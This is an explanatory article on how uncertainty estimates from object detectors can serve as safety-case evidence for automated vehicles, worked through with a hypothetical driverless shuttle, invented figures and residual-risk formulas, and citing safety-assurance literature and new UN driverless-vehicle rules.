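# Uncertainty estimates as evidence in perception safety cases

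## Safety cases, object detectors and uncertainty estimates

An object detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles depend on detectors to find the people and vehicles they must avoid. Many detectors can also estimate how uncertain their output is, and developers use that estimate to slow or stop the vehicle when perception looks unreliable. Developers have to justify how much safer this makes the vehicle, if at all, in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

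For example, a driverless shuttle might run on a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital. In heavy rain it approaches a pedestrian in a dark coat, and its front camera produces a smeared, low-contrast image. The detector missed people in images like this during testing, so the developer has added an uncertainty monitor, a runtime check that uses an uncertainty estimate to flag outputs or scenes that should not be trusted. An alarm triggers a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing, stopping or relying on another sensor. In this case, the shuttle slows from 30 to 10 km/h.

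The developer now wants credit for the monitor, meaning the amount of risk reduction that the safety case attributes to it. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in heavy rain. If the monitor flags nine in ten of those misses early enough to act on, and slowing down then always prevents the collision, the developer can claim one dangerous miss per thousand pedestrians. That claim depends on the monitor coverage, the nine in ten, so the developer needs evidence for that figure.

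### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers usually build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework, gives "The train is safe" as a typical claim. Evidence consists of artefacts, such as test reports, that establish facts relevant to a claim. An argument is the bridging rule that connects the evidence and any lesser claims to the claim they support.

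For the shuttle, the top claim might be that the risk of hitting a pedestrian on this route is acceptably low. One claim beneath it would be that the monitor flags at least 90% of hazardous misses in heavy rain, and the evidence would be a log of rainy test drives. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the log supports the claim. It does so only if rain on the test drives resembled rain on the route, somebody found and counted every miss, and the alarms came early enough for the shuttle to brake in time.

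A defeater is a reason that would make a claim fail. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose developer claims that it can fly safely in the current wind. The claim holds unless the drone meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Similarly, a defeater for the claim that the shuttle's monitor flags 90% of misses is that water on the lens could blur the image but leave the uncertainty estimate low.

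The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a systematic search for defeaters an essential part of the safety case, because the people who write the case are trying to support the system and are therefore prone to confirmation bias. One remedy it proposes is a countercase, a full argument for the opposite of the top claim. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if the team cannot refute a defeater with evidence, it must change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

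An assessor is a person or body, independent of the developers, who judges whether the safety case is sound. The assessor looks for defeaters that the developers overlooked, tests their assumptions, and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claim as stated. Poor documentation makes this harder. Gohar and colleagues found that teams document defeaters in an ad hoc way, often without the reasons for raising or dismissing them, so a reviewer may see only the finished argument and none of the challenges that were considered. The assessor can accept the shuttle's 90%, allow a smaller figure, or allow none.

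Regulators now rely on this kind of judgement. A United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and they take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further testing, but the draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The general standard, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), is driving at least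 as well as a competent human. The rules don't specify how much a monitor can be relied on in the rain, so the shuttle's developer has to argue for a figure and then keep checking it.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement, continued during operation, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the shuttle, a useful SPI would be the share of late braking events in rain that occurred without a prior alarm.

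### Harm without a fault

A shuttle's object detector can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works and the software runs as written. Traditional functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a failed component or a software bug. ISO 21448 addresses harm caused by functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a function's specification or performance rather than faults. A triggering condition is a condition in a driving scenario, such as glare or heavy rain, that turns such an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

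*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies this vocabulary to neural networks. A specification insufficiency arises when developers have not properly defined what the system should do. They may have written requirements for "pedestrians" without deciding whether a person sitting on the kerb under an umbrella counts. A performance insufficiency lies in the trained network, which may produce unpredictable outputs for previously unseen inputs or different outputs for nearly identical images.

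Burton and Herd also separate known triggering conditions from unknown ones. Heavy rain is known, so the shuttle's developer can collect rainy images, retrain the detector and measure the remaining errors. An unknown triggering condition is one that nobody considered when assembling the training and test data. A monitor seems most useful for unknown conditions, because an uncertainty estimate might rise in a situation nobody anticipated, but evidence for the monitor is also hardest to get for these conditions.

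The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. It limits how much the argument has to cover. Sidley reports that the draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users. If heavy rain is outside the shuttle's ODD, the shuttle must recognise it and stop operating, and the monitor only has to help with that. If heavy rain is inside the ODD, the safety case must show that the risk of driving through it is acceptable. Both cases require a definition of "heavy", presumably in millimetres per hour.

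### From image to list

In a common detector design, the network converts the image's pixels into a grid of numerical features, from which it generates candidate boxes, called proposals, often thousands per image. It gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1 for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The detector then discards proposals whose highest score is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression compares boxes of the same class that overlap heavily and keeps only the one with the highest score. The detector reports the list of remaining boxes, and in a simple system the software that plans the shuttle's path receives only that list.

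Some invented numbers show how much disappears along the way. On a dry day three proposals surround the pedestrian, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 removes the last, duplicate removal deletes the second, and the list contains one pedestrian at 0.91. In heavy rain the same three proposals score 0.44, 0.38 and 0.12, and the list is empty. The pedestrian has become a missed object, a real and relevant object for which the detector reports nothing. (The network may also generate no proposal there at all, which leaves no score to inspect.)

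Developers can estimate a detector's uncertainty in several ways. The simplest is to use its confidence score. They can also run the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off different random parts of the network each time, or through several separately trained networks, and measure how much the outputs disagree. They can train the detector to output a variance for each box's position. Or they can measure how far the current image's features lie from those of the training images.

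A confidence score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency of correct detections. For example, about 90% of detections scored 0.9 should be correct. Networks are not automatically calibrated. Burton and Herd point out that the outputs of a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into numbers that add up to one, may not indicate the actual probability of being correct. The theory that would justify reading them as probabilities assumes large enough samples and training data that match real inputs, and both assumptions often fail in practice.

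The mismatch is called dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it meets in use. For example, a detector trained on dry streets might be deployed in the rain. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, warn that shift can lower a model's performance while its stated confidence stays high. This is a problem for the shuttle because the monitor relies on this kind of signal.

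### Two meanings of uncertainty

In this field, "uncertainty" refers to two different quantities. One is the model's uncertainty about an output, which a computer on the shuttle calculates for every image. The other is the assessor's uncertainty about the safety argument, which changes when someone produces new evidence or finds a new defeater. Burton and Herd call this second kind assurance uncertainty and define it as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the argument is complete and valid.

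Their account starts from a contract. Write *A* for the assumptions about the ODD and the surrounding system, *M*(*i*) for the model's output on input *i*, and *G* for the guarantee that the output must satisfy, for example that it locates hazardous objects to within 20 cm. Ideally *G* holds for every input that satisfies *A*. Some errors always remain in realistic applications, so the requirement becomes probabilistic:

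P( *G* holds for *M*(*i*), given that *i* satisfies *A* ) ≥ acceptance criterion

The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD, but nobody knows those weights for a city street. The developer therefore estimates a failure rate from a finite set of samples, treating them as equally likely. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between this estimate and the failure rate in operation the "assurance gap".

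An example with invented figures shows how much a detector's failure rate on a test set can differ from its rate on the road. A test set holds 100,000 images, of which 2,000 show heavy rain. The detector fails on 5% of the rainy images and 0.1% of the others, which gives 198 failures and a measured rate of about 0.2%. On a route where a fifth of the images are rainy, the same detector fails on about 1.1% of images. This is more than five times the measured rate, and the difference comes entirely from the larger share of rainy images.

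Burton and Herd grade such doubts on a four-level scale borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world. Level 2 concerns statistical confidence, such as the width of the interval around a measured miss rate. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the problem well enough to know what to measure. More test images of the same kind narrow the interval at level 2 but don't reduce the doubts at levels 3 and 4, to which the assurance gap is particularly sensitive. Even the lower levels need care. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single-figure estimates of common metrics tend to overstate a model's performance.

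Their worked example, which is similar to the shuttle, is a pedestrian detector with a runtime check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Defining "unlike" precisely requires a definition of what is normal, and that definition is uncertain when the developers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Truly unusual inputs are rare, so the check has to be tested on sparse or synthetic data. It is also unclear how much such inputs contribute to the overall failure rate, so the check might work well and still address the wrong problem. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests, targeted experiments on what causes the errors, and a simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not. A developer who wants to use an uncertainty monitor as safety evidence faces the same objections.

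A low uncertainty estimate from the model therefore does not by itself make the assessor less uncertain. Suppose an ensemble of five networks agrees almost perfectly that the road ahead of the shuttle is clear. All five learned from similar data. If those data contained no one in a dark rain cape, all five can overlook the same person and still agree. Their agreement counts as evidence only if a separate test has shown that agreement goes with correct output in conditions like these. Citing the low value itself in support of the monitor would be circular, because it assumes the claim the assessor is examining. Conversely, a detector whose uncertainty estimate is often high could have a strong safety argument behind it if tests show that the high values reliably accompany the misses.

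In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) give a reason why a signal from inside the system is of limited use. They distinguish aleatory uncertainty (randomness), epistemic uncertainty (a known lack of knowledge) and ontological uncertainty, where the model omits something relevant and nobody is aware of the omission. For example, a model of two planets predicts their orbits well until a third planet disturbs them. They argue that redundant sensors and networks with uncertainty outputs can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, and that observation in the field suits it better.

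That may be slightly too pessimistic, because an estimator can respond to something its training data never contained. Eilers and colleagues trained an ensemble of agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid with familiar obstacles, then added a kind of obstacle that was not in the training data. The mean probability of hitting it was 4.2% without an uncertainty estimator. A basic estimator reduced this to 0.39% and a refined one to 0.25%, with false alarms in about 11% of cases.

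Eilers and colleagues chose the unfamiliar obstacle in their experiment and assumed that an agent would always avoid it after an alarm, which amounts to assuming a perfect fallback. The basic estimator also gave high readings on squares where two routes were equally good and nothing was dangerous. They list defeaters to their argument, including an incomplete definition of the operating environment and tests that miss unknown corner cases, and leave open whether such evidence would be rigorous enough for certification. If the experiment should reassure an assessor, it is because of the counts of collisions and false alarms, since the estimator's readings would not be enough alone.

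Burton and Herd hold that no convincing argument for acceptably low risk is conceivable with current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. They advise restricting the operating conditions first and relaxing the restrictions as field evidence accumulates. The shuttle would then begin service with heavy rain outside its ODD, and the developer would have to justify the 90% figure before relying on it.

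## How an uncertainty monitor is supposed to reduce risk

Suppose the shuttle's detector reports a pedestrian with a high uncertainty estimate. The shuttle could slow down, or its planning software could allow for the pedestrian being somewhere other than the reported position. An engineer could collect the image for retraining, or the operator could add the event to a fleet-wide count of unusual scenes. All four uses rely on the same estimate, but each needs a different claim in the safety case, and some of these claims are much easier to support than others.

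Using an uncertainty estimate to find weak spots during development requires the least of the estimate. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) treats a low-confidence pedestrian detection as a sign of a possible weakness in the model, which developers should diagnose and fix, for example by adding training data. If the estimate points to the wrong images, the developers lose some time. The safety case need not claim anything about the estimate, because it relies on the miss rate of the retrained detector, which the developers measure afresh. However, a search guided only by uncertainty will miss the errors that the detector makes with high confidence.

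Monitoring the fleet for drift requires a claim about frequencies. Czarnecki and Salay propose counting novel inputs, for example with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If 2% of the shuttle's images count as novel in March and 6% in November, the operator has a reason to investigate, even if nobody can tell which images were dangerous. The safety case has to include the claim that this share rises when conditions change in a way that matters for safety, and that it rises soon enough for the operator to respond. The share is therefore a candidate for an SPI, but it can't protect a pedestrian who is already in front of the shuttle.

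Triggering a fallback is more demanding, because individual readings matter. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, compare this use to hardware diagnostics, which detect a fault at runtime so that the system can react. ISO 26262 uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of faults that such a mechanism detects. A fault is either present or absent, so the developer must turn a continuous estimate into a yes or no. The developer must also list the faults separately, because an estimate can work well for one and be useless for another. Examples of such faults are a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a car mistaken for a pedestrian, and a box turned by a few degrees.

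### Planning for several possible worlds

A planner can use uncertainty without any alarm. Planning software normally works with a single world model, a description of the scene in which a pedestrian has a definite position and speed. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a set of possible world models instead. The method builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules for matters such as following distance and right of way, which guarantee no collisions if everyone follows them. For each state of the world *s*, the rules define a set of safe actions, Safe(*s*). *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* (Czarnecki) points out that the rule for following distance assumes perfect perception.

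Suppose the true state is *s* and the detector reports *s′*. The error is harmless if both states allow the same actions, as when the shuttle mistakes a person standing far from the road for one who is walking there. It becomes dangerous if Safe(*s′*) contains an action that is unsafe in *s*. An imprecise world model *S* therefore contains every state that remains credible at a chosen confidence level. A speed becomes an interval, and a class such as "cyclist" widens to a broader one such as "road user". The planner may take only those actions that are safe in all of these states:

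Safe(*S*) = the actions that belong to Safe(*s*) for every *s* in *S*

If *S* contains the true state, any action the planner chooses is safe in that state. For example, suppose the shuttle needs 15 metres to stop and the camera places a pedestrian between 14 and 20 metres ahead. Continuing at the same speed would be acceptable at 20 metres but not at 14, so the planner has to slow down. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how testers can apply the same idea. They compute the safe actions from the detector's world model and from a more accurate reference, then check whether any action that is safe according to the detector's model is unsafe according to the reference.

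The safety case must then claim that *S* contains the true state with the stated probability. Czarnecki's example sets different levels for different facts. Whether something obstructs the lane must be determined at a level of 10⁻⁹, presumably the permitted chance of error, all the time. Whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a static object needs only 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time, because the planner can treat an unidentified obstruction cautiously. In 2019, Czarnecki conceded that developers could not assure machine learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in longer-term, anticipatory risk reduction. A level of 10⁻⁹ is still far beyond what anyone could confirm by counting errors on a test set. An interval around a reported position also does not account for a person the detector missed.

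Other designs do not require safety in every credible world. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) chooses a safety margin such that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a risk threshold. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to decide how large a set of answers must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Its robot planner achieves a user-specified mission completion rate without a model of the sensor noise. The guarantee holds on the road only if conditions there resemble the held-out data, so dataset shift threatens this approach too.

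Uncertainty estimates can also let a vehicle drive less defensively. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, 2025) found that a driving agent with unreliable perception became defensive. When the agent also received the current uncertainty as an input, it adapted to the situation and generally finished its task faster while still accounting for risk.

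### The argument for a runtime alarm

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a safety-case template for the arrangement the shuttle's developer has chosen, an alarm and a fallback. In the template, a machine-learning sensor works inside a layer of simpler "guards". The template includes claims that the sensor performs as required, that the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted range, and that a recovery action brings it back. Most of the difficulty is in justifying a side claim that these parts together deliver the safety property.

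Guards differ in what they monitor. An environment guard, such as a light sensor on a drone that cannot fly in the dark, checks the surrounding conditions. A health guard checks the network for signs of stress, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within known limits. An uncertainty estimate can serve as an environment guard or a health guard, but a method that works for one may not work for the other.

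Learned confidence and attribution-based confidence detect different problems. In learned confidence, the network outputs a prediction *P* and a confidence *k* between 0 and 1. Training scores the blend *kP* + (1 − *k*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer, and adds a penalty for low *k*. A low *k* therefore improves the score only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. This can reveal that a system is operating outside the situations it was trained for, but *k* is not a probability, so the developer has to find an alarm threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes. Attribution-based confidence alters the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction and counts how often the prediction stays the same. This reveals instability, but the method is unsuitable as an environment guard because many variants of an unfamiliar image may all produce the same wrong answer.

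Whichever method the developer picks, the argument for the shuttle's alarm rests on five premises:

- Hazardous failures of the detector raise the uncertainty estimate above the alarm threshold.
- The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.
- The fallback leads to a safe outcome.
- False alarms add little risk.
- All of this holds across the ODD.

The safety argument requires that a known share of hazardous failures raise the uncertainty estimate, and the developer can try to measure that share. Other failures may leave the estimate low, because a detector can be wrong and certain at once, as when all five networks in an ensemble miss the same person in a dark rain cape. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that confidence computed as part of the prediction is unlikely to be diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. A separate guard, such as a rain sensor, can cover some of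 the failures the estimate misses. This argument is reasonable as long as the developer counts the right failures.

The time needed to respond to an alarm is easier to work out. Slowing from 30 to 10 km/h at 2 m/s², a fairly firm deceleration for standing passengers, takes 2.8 seconds and about 15 metres. A half-second delay for computing and the brakes adds another 4 metres. An alarm that comes when the pedestrian is 12 metres away is therefore too late, although it would count as a success in a test on still images. The uncertainty estimate may well rise only when the pedestrian is close enough to leave some trace in the image. Methods that run the network several times also need more computing power and add latency, as Aravantinos and Schlicht note.

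The developer can gain time by having the monitor raise the alarm about the scene rather than the person. A smeared image of an empty street is a reason to slow down before anyone steps off the kerb. Whether such an early alarm counts as a success depends on the time window used to score it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a top speed of 50 km/h and let its monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. A safety case for the shuttle needs an equally explicit window and must use the same one for coverage and for false alarms.

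Even a timely alarm does not locate the pedestrian. At 10 km/h the shuttle still moves almost 3 metres per second towards a person the camera has not detected, and switching to another sensor helps only if that sensor detects them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may fail together because they share sensors, internal states or clocks, and it calls for tests of failed handoffs between them. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing.

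A good fallback therefore needs less information than normal driving. Bloomfield and colleagues implement recovery in conventional software, which engineers know how to verify, and suggest an "eyes closed" strategy, such as slowing and stopping, for when every sensor fails. The safe response depends on the vehicle. The small robot in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) backs up slightly and turns when the estimated competency of its perception falls below a threshold, but a shuttle with a bus behind it cannot safely do the same.

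False alarms are also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect the shuttle to brake. Terrosi and colleagues describe rear-end collisions after hard braking as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. A developer can make false alarms rarer or make the response to alarms milder. *Increasing Resilience of Automated Vehicles Against Misperception* (2024) takes the first approach. It looks for a way to rewrite the condition that triggers a safety-critical manoeuvre so that false positives stay below a socially acceptable rate and true positives are as frequent as that limit allows. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal take the second approach in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*. Their vehicle responds to unreliable hazard messages from outside by slowing within comfort limits, and takes more drastic action only after its own sensors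 confirm the hazard. The same design would suit an uncertainty alarm, but gentle braking prevents fewer collisions.

A monitor can do well on average but badly in particular conditions. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the false alarm rate doubled from the least to the most trained version of the driving network when there were twice as many vehicles as usual, but hardly changed with the usual number. The natural response is to make separate claims for rain, darkness and heavy traffic, and to remove from the ODD any condition in which the monitor performs too poorly. This requires much more testing, because five kinds of weather, three light levels and four traffic densities already make 60 combinations. The test drives may contain no hazardous failures in most of them.

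### How much risk remains

A simple formula combines these premises:

*R* = *r*(1 − *c*·*f*) + *a*·*h*

- *R* is the residual risk, in harmful events per hour.
- *r* is the number of hazardous perception failures per hour, each of which would cause harm without the monitor.
- *c* is the monitor coverage, the share of those failures that the monitor flags early enough to act on.
- *f* is the share of flagged failures in which the fallback prevents the harm.
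- *a* is the number of false alarms per hour.
- *h* is the average harm per false alarm, measured against one hazardous failure that nothing prevents. If *h* is 0.001, a thousand false alarms do as much harm as one such failure.

The product *c*·*f* is the share of hazardous failures that the monitor and fallback together keep from causing harm. Suppose *r* is 0.001 per hour, *c* is 0.9, *f* is 0.95, *a* is 0.1 per hour and *h* is 0.001. Then *c*·*f* is 0.855, so 14.5% of the failures still cause harm, at a rate of 0.000145 per hour. False alarms add 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per hour. The total is 0.000245 per hour, about a quarter of the 0.001 per hour without the monitor.

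The developer had hoped for a tenfold reduction in risk because the monitor flags nine failures in ten. That would require a fallback that always works and false alarms that add no risk. Even if the monitor flagged every failure and the fallback always worked, the reduction would only just reach tenfold, because the false alarms alone contribute 0.0001 to the risk.

The monitor reduces risk much less if the 90% refers to all errors rather than only hazardous ones. A test log might contain 1,000 detector errors, of which 40 are hazardous. The rest are harmless, such as briefly missing a distant parked car. If the monitor flags 884 of the 960 harmless errors and 16 of the 40 hazardous ones, it has flagged 90% of all errors, but its coverage of hazardous failures is 0.4. With the other values unchanged, *c*·*f* falls to 0.38 and the residual risk rises to 0.00062 + 0.0001 = 0.00072 per hour,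 so the monitor reduces the risk by 28%.

The harmless errors also affect the other side of the formula. When the monitor flags one, the shuttle brakes without preventing any harm, so the event belongs in *a*, even though the detector was wrong and a machine-learning benchmark would count the flag as a success.

The following invented figures show how the parts of the formula trade off against each other. The hazardous failure rate *r* is 0.001 per hour throughout.

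| Case | *c* | *f* | *a* per hour | *h* | *R* per hour | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000245 | 4.1 |
| Low coverage of hazardous failures | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000720 | 1.4 |
| More sensitive alarm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000598 | 1.7 |
| Gentler braking | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000290 | 3.4 |
| Perfect coverage and fallback | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000100 | 10 |

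The more sensitive alarm catches more hazardous failures than the one in the worked example, but it leaves the shuttle with more than twice the risk. In general, the monitor is worth having only if *r*·*c*·*f* exceeds *a*·*h*. This is harder to achieve with a better detector, because *r* shrinks but the false alarms may not decrease.

None of these inputs appears in an ordinary detector benchmark. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) finds the same gap in published safety-case templates. It cites two sample claims from Bloomfield and colleagues. The first is that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

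Their own template starts from the probability that a perception error leads to a crash and divides it among "hazardous misperception patterns". A pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In their example, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic turns too early if the detector misses the oncoming vehicle, or misjudges its speed, over several frames. For each pattern, the developer has to bound how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows. The developer must also show that the patterns cover all the dangerous sequences. The template then breaks the error rates down by conditions that affect only perception, until it reaches single-frame error rates that developers can test.

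Suppose a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path once in ten hours of heavy rain, the detector misses one such pedestrian in a hundred for long enough to matter, and each of these misses leads to a collision. Then *r* is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 per hour of heavy rain. A miss that lasts a single frame does not count, because the shuttle can still brake if the detector finds the pedestrian a tenth of a second later. The developer therefore has to define which misses count towards *r*, and use the same definition when measuring *c*. Salay and colleagues give, as an example, a pattern in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

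The template assumes that every other component works as designed, so a camera fault, for instance, needs separate treatment. Its main weakness seems to be the claim that the list of patterns is complete, because unknown triggering conditions are hard to list.

### Errors removed and outputs lost

Researchers often compare uncertainty estimates using a simpler trade-off. Henne and colleagues (2020) measured the errors that remain after a system rejects its uncertain outputs against the usable outputs that remain. Bloomfield and colleagues plot a similar trade-off for several confidence measures. Suppose a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 images, and the monitor rejects 1,000 images, including 400 of the mislabeled ones. Errors fall from 5% to 1% of all images, and correct, usable outputs fall from 95% to 89%. Both measurements are needed because a monitor that rejects everything leaves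 no errors but also no usable outputs.

The comparison helps a developer choose between methods, but it cannot provide *c* or *a* because it gives every error the same weight and counts images, whereas the formula uses events per hour. For example, Terrosi and colleagues' monitor raised a false alert in about 0.5% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is 180 alert frames per hour. Many would be consecutive frames of the same alarm, but grouping them would have to reduce the number by a factor of about 1,800 to reach the 0.1 per hour in the worked example.

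More recent work measures the trade-off in the behaviour of the vehicle rather than in single outputs. Grabowsky compared both how fast an agent completes its task and how it handles risk. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends evaluating runtime monitors by both the reduction in harm and the availability of the system. For the shuttle, this would mean reporting the number of collisions prevented and the number of trips completed without an unnecessary stop.

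### When monitor and detector fail together

A developer who cannot find enough hazardous failures to test the detector and monitor together cannot instead test them separately and multiply their failure rates. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor overlooks 6% of difficult scenes, it does not follow that both fail for only 0.06% of pedestrians. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, nobody may claim that the pair fails once in a million, even when separate teams built them.

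The reason is that some demands are harder than others. When one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, which makes a failure of the other channel more likely. Write *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for the two channels' failure probabilities on a particular demand, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for their averages over all demands. Then

P(both fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels. Testing each channel separately measures *p*₁ and *p*₂ but not the covariance.

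An invented example shows how much it can matter that the detector and the monitor both fail more often in hard encounters. Suppose 90% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians are easy and 10% are hard. The detector misses 0.1% of the pedestrians in easy encounters and 10% in hard ones, an average of 1.09%. The monitor stays silent in 1% of easy encounters and 50% of hard ones, an average of 5.9%. Multiplying the averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.064%, which implies that the monitor catches 94% of the misses. The correct rate is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.5%, which is nearly eight times as high and means that the monitor catches 54% of the misses.

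This calculation still treats the two failures as independent within each group, which is optimistic when the uncertainty estimate uses the detector's own weights. The same gap in the training data can make the detector miss the pedestrian and keep the uncertainty estimate low. Training a separate monitor avoids shared weights, but the monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the component it monitors, so both would receive a smeared image.

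Additional sensors help only to the extent that their failures differ. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would reach 0.991. They add that sensors may all fail on an object that was absent from the training data. Independence is also hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that a self-driving car's guards usually need machine learning to perceive other road users. They describe a spectrum of safety arguments, from those that give machine-learning components no credit to those that give them full credit. An argument that relies on an uncertainty estimate computed inside the detector must give a good deal of credit to the component that the monitor is supposed to guard.

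Littlewood and Rushby do find a case where multiplication is valid. It needs a second channel so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail critically, however long it operates. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code had a simpler hard-wired backup. They assume, conservatively, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. Whether the backup is perfect is fixed by its design and does not depend on the demand, so the probability that both channels fail is at most the main channel's failure rate times the probability that the backup is imperfect. Assessors then add a term *C* for causes of failure common to both channels. The paper suggests 10⁻⁵ for this term. If the main channel's failure rate is 10⁻³ and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵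 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This argument doesn't work for an uncertainty monitor. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the shuttle's monitor is already known to fail to flag some misses. The shared camera would also make *C* much larger. A simple braking function with its own distance sensor is a better candidate, though it would also have to complete testing without a failure.

Measuring coverage on the detector's failures avoids the multiplication, but the figure is valid only for the detector that produced those failures. Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens when a network improves but its monitor stays the same. They saved five successive versions of a driving network during training and ran each on 2,400 simulated trips with varying traffic. The monitor was a conventional braking function that used lidar, a laser distance sensor that the network did not use. They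 recorded every trip without the monitor and replayed it with emergency braking enabled just before each crash, to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

In normal traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 per kilometre in the second version to 0.29 in the fifth. The monitor's coverage also fell, from 76% to 57%, because a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds it could not prevent. As a result, the crash rate of the complete vehicle rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. A developer who assumed the monitor's coverage had not changed would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual figure was 0.174.

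These crash rates are far from those of any real vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues trained the network only briefly so that they would have many crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. Their monitor could not cause crashes, and it was not an uncertainty estimate. An estimate that depends on the network's weights could well be more sensitive to retraining, which changes the monitor along with the detector.

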